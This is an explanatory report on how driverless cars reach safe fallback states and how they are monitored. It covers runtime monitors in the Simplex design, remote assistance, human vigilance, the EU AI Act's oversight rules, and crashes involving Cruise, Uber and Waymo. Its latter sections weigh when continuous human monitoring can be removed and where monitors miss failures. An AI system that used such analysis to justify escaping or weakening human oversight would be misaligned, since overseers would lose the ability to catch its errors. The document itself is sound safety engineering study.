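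The difference between the first two types matters most on a bend. A car braking at a moderate 4 m/s² from 60 mph needs about 90 metres to stop. If it starts braking at the beginning of a bend with a radius of 500 metres and continues straight ahead, it will stop about 8 metres, or more than two lane widths, from where it would have stopped in its lane. A straight stop is therefore mainly useful on a straight road or when the steering has failed.

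Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, describe a minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk in the circumstances, which may still be more risk than anyone would accept. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a car that brakes without analysing its environment isn't performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, the manoeuvre meant to reach that condition, although it might end up somewhere safe by luck.

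### Whether stopping in a live lane qualifies

A car standing in a freeway lane is stable and stopped, so it could meet the definition even with lorries approaching at 60 mph. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, discusses this problem in a post for Stanford CIS, the university's Center for Internet and Society. He gives three examples of a level 4 car that stops in a live lane, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help:

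- The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, and the car physically cannot reach the shoulder.
- A blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable for every vehicle.
- The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors, so it cannot tell whether its path to the shoulder is clear.

In the first two cases, no driving system could have done better. After the deer strike, however, the car can still move and the shoulder may well be free. The only thing preventing the car from pulling over is that the driving system can no longer detect its surroundings.

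Smith would therefore define two conditions. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the best state that this driving system can reach, given its limitations. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state that a working driving system should reach in the same vehicle and surroundings. Stopping in the lane meets both conditions after the driveshaft breaks or the road becomes impassable. After the deer strike, it meets only the attainable one, and Smith counts this as a failure of the driving system, though not always a blameworthy one.

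His main argument is that the current definition is circular. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state a system can reach, then a car that can only stop in its own lane always reaches it. That car would qualify as level 4, and so would the typical level 3 car, which stops in its lane when the person in the driver's seat fails to take over. The distinction between the two levels would disappear.

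Smith concedes that the driving system is difficult to separate from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. But his proposal has a practical advantage that probably outweighs this difficulty. Under the current definition, a manufacturer that leaves out a backup power supply lowers the standard its car has to meet when the main supply fails. Smith's definition would keep the standard the same, so the car would fail to meet it.

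### Why a car needs several fallback states

*Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems* (Gyllenhammar, Brännström et al., 2021) argues that a car needs a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because its capabilities can degrade in so many ways. If its only fallback were to stop in its lane, it would block a freeway because of one dirty camera. Pulling onto the shoulder can't be the only fallback either, because a steering failure could make that impossible.

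A simple hierarchy for a freeway might be:

1. Continue at a lower speed.
2. Leave at the next exit and park.
3. Stop on the shoulder.
4. Stop in the lane while steering.
5. Brake in a straight line.

The car would normally choose the highest option that its remaining functions allow and move down the list if something else failed. The first option is fail-degraded and the others are fail-safe, provided the place where the car stops is safe. But the order can't be fixed for every emergency, because a car with a burning battery should stop and let its passengers out rather than drive on to the next exit.

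The risk also depends on how long a car spends in each state. Suppose standing in a live lane is ten times as dangerous per minute as standing on the shoulder. Five minutes in the lane would then be less dangerous than two hours on the shoulder waiting for a tow truck.

Kröger and Brettin found that regulations barely cover what should happen after the stop. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. If the cause remains, a remote operator may have to choose between leaving the car where it is and moving it slowly to a better place. Moving it can make things worse, because the connection could drop halfway, damaged steering could send the car into a faster lane, or the movement could surprise drivers who expected it to stay still.

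The operator may have no acceptable option. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps be barred from any road where it could not stop with acceptable risk, even if it can drive there well. A car with nobody on board to take over needs somewhere to stop, but the restriction would be severe and might exclude many long bridges and tunnels without shoulders.

They also listed nearly 30 reasons for a car to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre and, with up to eight participants, traced the possible consequences of five. The car could stop as intended in most of the cases they examined, but in some it would have carried on in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. This led them to ask whether such cars need continuous outside monitoring.

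### The Simplex design

Software that has just made a serious mistake is unreliable at deciding whether to keep driving, so the *Simplex* design gives this decision to a separate component. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's three parts. A complex controller, which can be a neural network, performs well but is not guaranteed to be safe. A safe controller does something much simpler, such as halting. A runtime monitor decides which of the two is in control.

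The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if the safe controller can keep the system within its safety limits indefinitely from that state. A common rule is to switch before the system leaves the set of recoverable states, with a margin for how far it could move before the next check.

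Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with brakes that can slow it at a rate *a*. Its state is recoverable if the gap *d* satisfies

d ≥ v² / 2a

A car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) that can brake at 6 m/s² needs a gap of at least 33.3 metres to stop. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the complex controller, at its worst, accelerates at 3 m/s² until the next check. The car would cover 2 metres and reach 20.3 m/s in that time, and would need another 34.3 metres to stop. The monitor should therefore switch as soon as the gap falls below about 36.4 metres.

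As long as the assumptions hold, the car stops in time however badly the complex controller behaves. To get this guarantee, engineers need to verify only the monitor and the brakes, not the neural network. That makes Simplex attractive for learned systems, whose behaviour on new inputs is hard to predict.

But the guarantee holds only if the assumptions do. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², a monitor using the dry-road rule will still switch at 36.4 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 30 mph. A more cautious rule would prevent this, but the safe controller would then take over more often than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the whole design's success as depending on a switching rule that is safe without sacrificing too much performance. If control returned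 to the complex controller at the same 36.4 metres, it could flip back and forth, so designers can require a larger gap before switching back.

Nesti and colleagues tested the design on an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and on a small rover. They could calculate a recoverable region for the pendulum, but the rover's surroundings were too varied for that, so they used a *safety envelope*, a set of limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. In both experiments, the fallback helped contain faults in the learned component.

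They also kept the neural network and the safety functions in isolated parts of the same computer. This matters because the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. If an operating system crash also stops the monitor, the guarantee is lost.

The safe controller does not have to stop the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the safe controller in Auto GCAS performs a preset roll and pull-up.

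The hard part for a driverless car is choosing where to stop. Stolte and colleagues describe a German system called Safe Halt, which relies on the normal driving software to continually prepare an emergency path to a suitable stopping place. If that software fails, Safe Halt takes over and follows the path, using separate obstacle detection to set a safe speed. This works well if the software suddenly crashes, because the path was prepared while the software was still working. It is much less useful if the software has misread the scene, because the emergency path may then lead through the closed lane.

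### The dependability cage

Another approach is to hand the difficult decision to a person. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method for parcel vans. A runtime monitor on the van, called a *dependability cage*, checks for problems, and an operator in a remote control centre helps to resolve them.

The cage calculates a safe zone around the van from its speed and steering, and counts the LiDAR points inside that zone. If there are too many, it treats them as an obstacle. It also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops if leaves cover the lens or the light is poor. If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop and alerts the operator.

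The van has four main modes:

| Mode | Who drives | Who is responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomous driving | The van | The van |
| Limited autonomous driving | The van, with a smaller safe zone | The van and the operator |
| Remote manual driving | The operator | The operator |
| Emergency stop | Nobody | The operator, until the problem is solved |

For example, a rubbish bin might narrow the road so much that the van cannot pass at its normal distance. The van stops, and the operator checks the camera images and switches it to limited autonomous driving. The van then squeezes past while the operator watches, ready to stop it. Afterwards, the van requests a return to full autonomy and the operator confirms. If a person is playing with a ball in the road, the operator waits for them to leave. If leaves are covering the camera, the operator has to ask someone nearby, such as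 the postman, to remove them.

Aniculaesei and colleagues wrote the rules for changing modes as a state machine, so a program can check every reachable state against the safety requirements. Their safety argument assumes negligible delays between the sensors, the van and the control centre. It covers only the switching logic, so it can't show that the LiDAR will detect every obstacle.

They tried the method on a one-eighth-scale model car and then on a full-sized electric vehicle at a test track in Brunswick, Germany. The full-sized vehicle drove towards a stationary object at 5 to 20 m/s, and the cage requested an emergency stop 1 metre before impact. If braking began at that distance, it was too late. To stop within 1 metre, a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s needs a deceleration of 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can usually provide, and one travelling at 20 m/s needs 200 m/s². The test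 therefore shows that the cage detected the object and requested the change of mode, but not that the vehicle could avoid a collision. In another test, the cage correctly detected a translucent bag over the camera.

The demonstrations covered a few planned scenarios and produced no failure rates. The cage has no check for novel situations, though the researchers plan to add one. Diagonal cones with a wide gap between them would leave the safe zone empty and the camera image sharp, so the van would drive on. The method reduces the van's autonomy gracefully, but it depends on an operator who watches continuously during limited autonomous driving and responds promptly after every emergency stop.

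### The Cruise crash: choosing the wrong safe state

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too, and stopped with her underneath it. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching roughly 7 mph before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

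Cruise said in a recall notice the following month that the car's collision-detection software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over and clear the road after a side impact, but in this case it should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay still in the same situation.

The car carried out its fallback much as its designers intended, and the fallback caused further injury. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, but with a person under the car it was the worst option available. A fallback is therefore safe only if the system correctly identifies which state is safe, and it has to do so just after something has gone wrong, when its information about its surroundings is least reliable.

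A human driver who had felt the impact would probably have got out to look. A driverless car can't do that, but after any collision it can't explain, it can stay still until a person has checked. This would sometimes block a road needlessly, but dragging someone is so much worse than a delay that the car should stay still even if there is only a very small chance that someone is underneath.

In addition to the recall, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because of what the company had disclosed about the dragging. Cruise later admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

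### The San Francisco blackout: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly one-third of San Francisco and disabled traffic lights across the city. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

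Suppose a fleet has 800 cars, and its remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute, so hardly any cars wait. In a blackout, each moving car asks every 15 minutes, which would make 53 requests a minute if all 800 were moving, more than the staff can answer. Stopped cars accumulate until about 200 are waiting and 600 are moving, because 600 moving cars make 40 requests a minute. Each stopped car then waits about five minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

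If the cars requested confirmation half as often, they would make about 27 requests a minute, and the queue would almost disappear. Waymo's solution is essentially to reduce these requests by giving cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It also promised to improve its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

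The solution is reasonable for power cuts, but some of those checks may have prevented mistakes. Waymo did not report how often the staff overruled a car, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the checks were adding. The update is also specific to one kind of emergency. An earthquake or a flood could produce many requests at once about something else.

Smith criticised the company on broader grounds in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He considers a car waiting for advice to be level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but thinks level 3 is arguably the better classification if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not. Many of the stopped cars failed his standard of the expected minimal risk condition, since the vehicle and, in many cases, the road would have allowed them to pull over.

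Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith had suggested possible causes including lost communications, cars that rejected advice, and poor systems for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account supports the idea that requests exceeded capacity, but Waymo didn't say whether better sorting would have helped. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In that case, answering requests in the order they arrive would waste time, because a car at the back of a jam can't move even with permission. The operator would have to treat the fleet as one system and free the cars at the front first.

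He and Matt Wansley had earlier called for emergency planning that involves local officials and covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads. Waymo's promise to work with the city's mayor on emergency plans is a step towards this.

The blackout shows why testing one car's fallback is not enough. A single car that stops and waits 30 seconds for advice causes little trouble, and a thousand such tests on separate days would all go well. But the fallback must also work when a city-wide event makes many machines need it within minutes. Besides the limit on remote staff, Kröger and Brettin note that a road shoulder may not have room for several vehicles from the same fleet, so even cars that need no advice could run out of places to stop.

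## Monitoring, and the argument for doing without it

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars had no drivers, and nobody was following each car on a screen. But remote staff answered the cars' requests while it lasted, and engineers changed the software afterwards. Both are forms of monitoring, though neither is continuous. It helps to separate six kinds, because they catch different problems at very different speeds:

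| Kind of monitoring | What it can catch | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A person on board | Anything that looks or feels wrong, including mistakes the system has not detected | One to several seconds, if the person is attentive |
| A person watching remotely | The same, as far as the cameras show it | The same, plus a network delay of a few tenths of a second |
| Remote assistance | Only situations in which the system asks for help | Seconds, or tens of seconds in a complicated scene |
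| Cross-checks between sensors | A sensor that disagrees with the others | Milliseconds |
| A runtime monitor | A breach of a rule that an engineer wrote in advance | A fraction of a second |
| Review of fleet data | Patterns across many trips, including mistakes nobody noticed at the time | Days to months |

People who call a system "unmonitored" usually mean that nobody on board or at a screen is watching it all the time. The other four kinds of monitoring often remain, and a device can still monitor the system continuously, as the runtime monitor does in a Simplex design.

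Remote assistance is too slow to prevent most collisions. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a remote assistant in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

### How well people watch

In the Second World War, British radar observers searched for German submarines from aircraft over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from a book on military crews, reports that detection fell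 by about 10% after half an hour and more slowly after that. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, includes results from three laboratories. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one of them, and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, which suggests that a company's instruction to stay alert is a poor main safeguard.

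Psychologists still disagree about the cause. People may become worse at telling a target from everything else, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or look away and think about something else. The second explanation is particularly worrying for people monitoring reliable machines. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of displays containing a target from 2% to 36%. When targets were rarer, people reported fewer of them and also raised fewer false alarms. A good driverless car makes dangerous mistakes in far less than 2% of what the person monitoring it sees.

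Lisanne Bainbridge described the resulting problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave the person with whatever they could not automate, which is often the hardest part, and the person gets less practice. She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training.

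A level 3 car reduces the need for vigilance by alerting the user, but the user still needs time to respond. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel 72 metres. Averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task, and less time if the situation was urgent. The studies generally stopped timing when the driver first steered, braked or took the wheel, so the results don't show whether the driver understood what was happening.

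At level 2 the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout, and many cars issue reminders. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, reported on 14 people who drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot. The drivers triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They usually responded quickly, but some seemed to learn the timing of the warnings and do other things in between, so the warnings did not necessarily keep them watching the road.

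### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat whose job was to monitor it and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before impact:

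- At about 6 seconds, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- At 5.6 seconds, the car's sensors detected the woman. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". Each time the label changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored where she had been, so it never predicted her path correctly.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold off braking for one second, in case the alarm was false and to let the operator take over.
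- At about 1 second, the operator looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond, according to the NTSB. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The operator spent nearly a third of the final trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

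Streaming a television show is an extreme lapse, so the crash doesn't show how attentive a typical safety driver is. But investigators considered long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it seldom fails. Uber had also done little to prevent this complacency. Five months before the crash, the company had gone from two operators per car to one, and supervisors rarely looked at video of the operators.

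Automatic emergency braking could probably have done better in this case. The car, a Volvo, had its own system, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two radars could have interfered with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Without any action by the operator, its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, also found that a standard car would have avoided the pedestrian or slowed down a lot.

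When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it changed the radar frequency and left Volvo's automatic braking on. It also went back to two operators and installed cameras that alert the operator if they look away from the road for several seconds.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the unchecked sensor

Automatic protection can be dangerous if it depends on a single sensor. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a flight-control function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air seemed too steep. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the crews lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

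On both flights the other sensor gave a very different reading, so comparing the two would have revealed the problem. A computer with two sensors can detect a disagreement but may not be able to tell which sensor is wrong, so the safest response is often to switch the function off. If there is a third sensor, the computer can usually identify the faulty one and ignore it. Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they differ by more than a set amount.

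Comparing sensors does not help if they all fail in the same way, for example because ice has covered them, or if they all work but the software misinterprets their data. A car's cameras and LiDAR could agree on the position of every cone while its software failed to recognise that the lane was closed.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and begin to counter it within about four seconds. Unlike the operator in Tempe, these pilots were paying close attention, but they had to deal with several warnings at once. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the manuals crews used before the first crash. A person who is watching carefully can still fail to intervene correctly if they don't understand what the machine is doing.

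### Remote assistance: staffing, delays and mistakes

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only give advice, and that a truck must stay safe even if nobody answers its request. Other companies gave similar assurances, but their practices differ. Tesla's remote operators can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla has since filed a crash report classified as a remote-operator collision. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but by February it had used the tool only in training.

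Waymo disclosed the most about staffing. Its *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 in an average hour, so if moving cars average 15 mph, about 1,600 are moving at once. Giving each of those cars its own watcher would take about 1,600 people on duty instead of 70.

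The staffing figure is not enough to work out how often the cars need help. If each request takes 30 seconds, the cars ask about once every 9 miles when assistants are busy 30% of the time, and once every 94 miles when they are busy 3% of the time. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, all seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. The report treats that frequency as essential information about how autonomous the cars are.

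Waymo argues in its letter to the senator that the number of requests is a poor measure of performance, because its cars ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed, and usually resolve the question before anyone answers. This is a fair point about the raw total, but it would be more useful for judging safety to know how often a car needed help and failed to ask, and how often an assistant gave the wrong answer. Waymo provides neither figure in the letter, and withholds details of incidents in which remote assistance played a part as confidential business information.

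Markey's office was also concerned about network delays, for which no federal standard exists. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo reported medians of 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds.

These delays would be serious for someone steering a car remotely, but they matter much less for an assistant giving advice, who also has to look at the scene and think. Waymo says a reply takes "a matter of seconds" in total, and Koopman estimates that understanding a complex scene could take tens of seconds or longer. An extra tenth of a second makes little difference, particularly if the car has already stopped.

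Wrong answers are a bigger problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records no crash, and five human drivers also passed the bus.

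The companies say that their cars will reject unsafe advice. That can work if an assistant suggests a path and the car sees a cyclist in it. It works badly when the car asks because it can't tell whether a signal is on, since it then has no good way to check the answer. Koopman makes the same point about traffic lights and concludes that remote assistants are essential to safety, even if companies call their advice optional. Markey's office wondered whether the assistant involved in the Austin incident had a US driving licence or was working with a delayed picture. The office's main worry was overseas staffing, but that doesn't explain this mistake because the assistant was in Michigan.

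A robotaxi operator also needs enough remote assistants to handle an emergency. After the San Francisco blackout, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, called for federal rules to ensure backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure (LexisNexis, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*).

### What the EU requires of human overseers

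Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
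- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

The article requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not require constant monitoring, which leaves room for remote assistance or periodic checks. It also does not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft, which the EU regulates under separate laws. The EU is supposed to take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

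A provider could supply everything on the list and still have an overseer who notices a problem too late, as the Tempe operator did despite having a brake pedal, a steering wheel and three weeks of training. Making people aware of automation bias also sounds like urging them to be attentive, which achieved nothing in Mackworth's experiments. A better test of oversight would be to introduce faults deliberately and measure how many the overseers catch in time.

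### Five premises for removing the watcher

People's poor record as watchers is a reason to want something better, but does not by itself show that a system is safe without them. An operator who wants to remove continuous human monitoring has to defend five premises:

1. The system's failure rate is acceptable.
2. Conditions will stay like those in which the operator collected its evidence.
3. The system notices when it meets something it cannot handle.
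4. It can then reach a safe state without help.
5. The remaining monitoring catches enough of the cases in which the system fails to notice a problem or fails to reach safety.

The first premise would be enough on its own if conditions never changed.

The failure rate can be misleading if the operator measured it with a watcher present. If a test car crashes once per million miles with a safety driver who prevents nine out of ten crashes, it would crash ten times as often without the driver. Developers can partly correct for this by simulating what would have happened after each intervention, and then removing the driver from a few cars at a time. Waymo no longer needs such corrections for its existing service, since its letter cites 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel and 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers had in the same areas. A company about to remove its first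 safety driver has no such record.

Growth makes it harder to argue that conditions will stay the same. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond. Cars with the same software also tend to react identically to a strange event, unlike human drivers, so one gap in the software can affect a whole fleet. Koopman gives the example of a city-wide loss of traffic lights in an interview with Yoshida, *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis cope, the other 20 may still block junctions during an emergency.

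Operators can reply that they expand in stages and can suspend the whole service if something goes wrong, as Waymo did in the blackout. Koopman would go further and hold a full-scale rehearsal. US airports must run such an exercise every three years, partly to expose mundane errors such as a wrong hospital phone number. A rehearsal for robotaxis would probably uncover similar mistakes, but only for the kinds of emergency someone thought to rehearse.

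The third premise, that the system detects what it cannot handle, is probably the weakest, because even the better detectors miss many unfamiliar inputs. This also undermines remote assistance, since a car that doesn't detect a problem won't request help. An operator can set its cars to request help more readily, as Waymo does, but this helps only when a car is moderately unsure, not when it is confident and wrong. The extra requests also lengthen the queue in an emergency.

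By contrast, engineers can test fairly directly whether a car reaches safety unaided. They can cut its network connection or disable a camera hundreds of times and see where it stops. Markey's office objects that companies tell their cars to pull over when the connection fails, which assumes that a car can pull over without guidance. Aurora responds that its trucks are required to be able to do this. That is not a test result, but a regulator could ask Aurora to demonstrate it. Such tests are less informative about cases like the Cruise crash, where the car was able to perform the manoeuvre but it was the wrong one.

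The remaining kinds of monitoring are all imperfect, but they may catch most problems between them because their gaps are different. Remote assistance needs a request, a runtime monitor needs a suitable rule, and a review of fleet data comes after the event. Reviewing fleet data also has one large advantage over a safety driver, because it can lead to a software update that corrects the whole fleet, whereas a driver who learns to watch out for school buses helps one car at a time.

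However, the update has to work. Waymo changed its software on 17 November 2025 after its cars had illegally passed school buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the change was enough and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. A year later the US regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Although some of the later incidents may reflect a larger fleet or closer attention from schools, reviewing the data had identified the problem without ending it.

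### How much a watcher adds

A simple calculation shows which premises matter most. Suppose a car meets a novel situation that it cannot handle every 10,000 miles. It detects 99% of them, and when it does, its fallback works 99.9% of the time. In 10 million miles the car meets 1,000 such situations:

- It fails to detect 10 of them, or one per million miles.
- It detects the other 990, and its fallback fails in about one of those, or one per 10 million miles.

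Undetected situations therefore cause about ten times as much trouble as failed fallbacks. The numbers are invented, but the table shows how the result changes when one or two of them do. The watcher in two of the rows is a person who catches half of the situations that the car fails to detect:

| | Undetected and not caught, per 10 million miles | Failed fallbacks, per 10 million miles | One dangerous case every |
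|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 0.9 million miles |
| Perfect fallback | 10 | 0 | 1 million miles |
| Watcher added | 5 | 1 | 1.7 million miles |
| 99.9% detection | 1 | 1 | 5 million miles |
| 99.9% detection and a watcher | 0.5 | 1 | 6.7 million miles |
| 90% detection | 100 | 0.9 | 0.1 million miles |

Perfecting the fallback barely helps, because the car never uses the fallback in situations it fails to detect. Adding the watcher nearly halves the number of dangerous cases, which is the same improvement as raising detection from 99% to 99.5%. Raising detection to 99.9% reduces the number much further and leaves the watcher little to catch.

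Ten undetected dangerous cases per 10 million miles is 100 per 100 million miles, and the human rate is 1.09 deaths over the same distance. If more than about one in 90 of the undetected cases killed somebody, those cases alone would give the car a higher death rate than human drivers.

Remote assistance can't reduce the number of undetected situations, and it can introduce errors in those the car does detect. Suppose the car asks for advice in all 990 detected situations, and in 1% of them gets a wrong answer and acts on it dangerously. That adds about ten dangerous cases per 10 million miles, nearly doubling the total. Knowing the error rate of remote assistants would therefore be very useful.

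The assumption that a watcher catches half is also a guess. In the three sets of laboratory results above, people had about 30 targets an hour to find. But someone who watches a car for 2,000 hours a year at 25 mph covers 50,000 miles, and would meet an undetected situation about once in 20 years. On the other hand, a car swerving between cones is much easier to notice than a faint mark on a radar screen. Watchers can also do harm. If a watcher takes over needlessly once every 10,000 miles, and one in 200 of those takeovers creates a dangerous situation, that adds five dangerous situations per 10 million miles, which cancels the benefit.

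Even without such mistakes, the cost of each dangerous case a watcher prevents depends heavily on how good the car already is. Watching 10 million miles of driving at 25 mph takes 400,000 hours. At $30 an hour, each dangerous case prevented costs $240,000 when the car detects 90% of novel situations, $2.4 million when it detects 99%, and $24 million when it detects 99.9%. An operator whose car detects 99.9% could reasonably spend the money on something else, provided it has good evidence for that figure.

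## Driverless cars: crash records and failures in unusual situations

Crash records are the best public evidence on whether cars can operate without continuous monitoring, but they don't show whether a car failed to notice a problem or noticed it and chose a bad fallback. Waymo has by far the largest record, and it is very good on city streets. But Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes in 2026, even after repairs, until California barred them from the state's freeways.

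### The insurers' study

The most independent comparison with human drivers comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the insurer-funded research body. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how Eric Teoh and other researchers there used the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The reports are not directly comparable with police records. Until 2025 a company had to report a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot, whereas people fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. The researchers therefore filtered the reports from 2021 to 2024:

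1. They removed hundreds of redundant records.
2. They removed incidents that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or happened while the automation was switched off. This left 736 crashes.
3. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene did not. Only 159 crashes, or 22%, passed.
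4. They calculated rates only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. Waymo had 89 of the 159 crashes, 64 of them with no human supervising.

Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, or 1.3 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places, which was therefore about 4.0 per million miles. Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes.

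Chance has only a modest effect on the main result. A 95% interval around 64 crashes runs from about 49 to 82, a reduction of 59% to 75%. The judgement in the third step could matter more. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so if the researchers had wrongly discarded as many Waymo crashes as they kept, the reduction would be only 36%. But they may well have kept too many, since people often avoid reporting a crash to protect their insurance premiums.

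The result varied a lot between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is harder to dismiss because Waymo has carried the public there since 2022.

### Waymo's own figures

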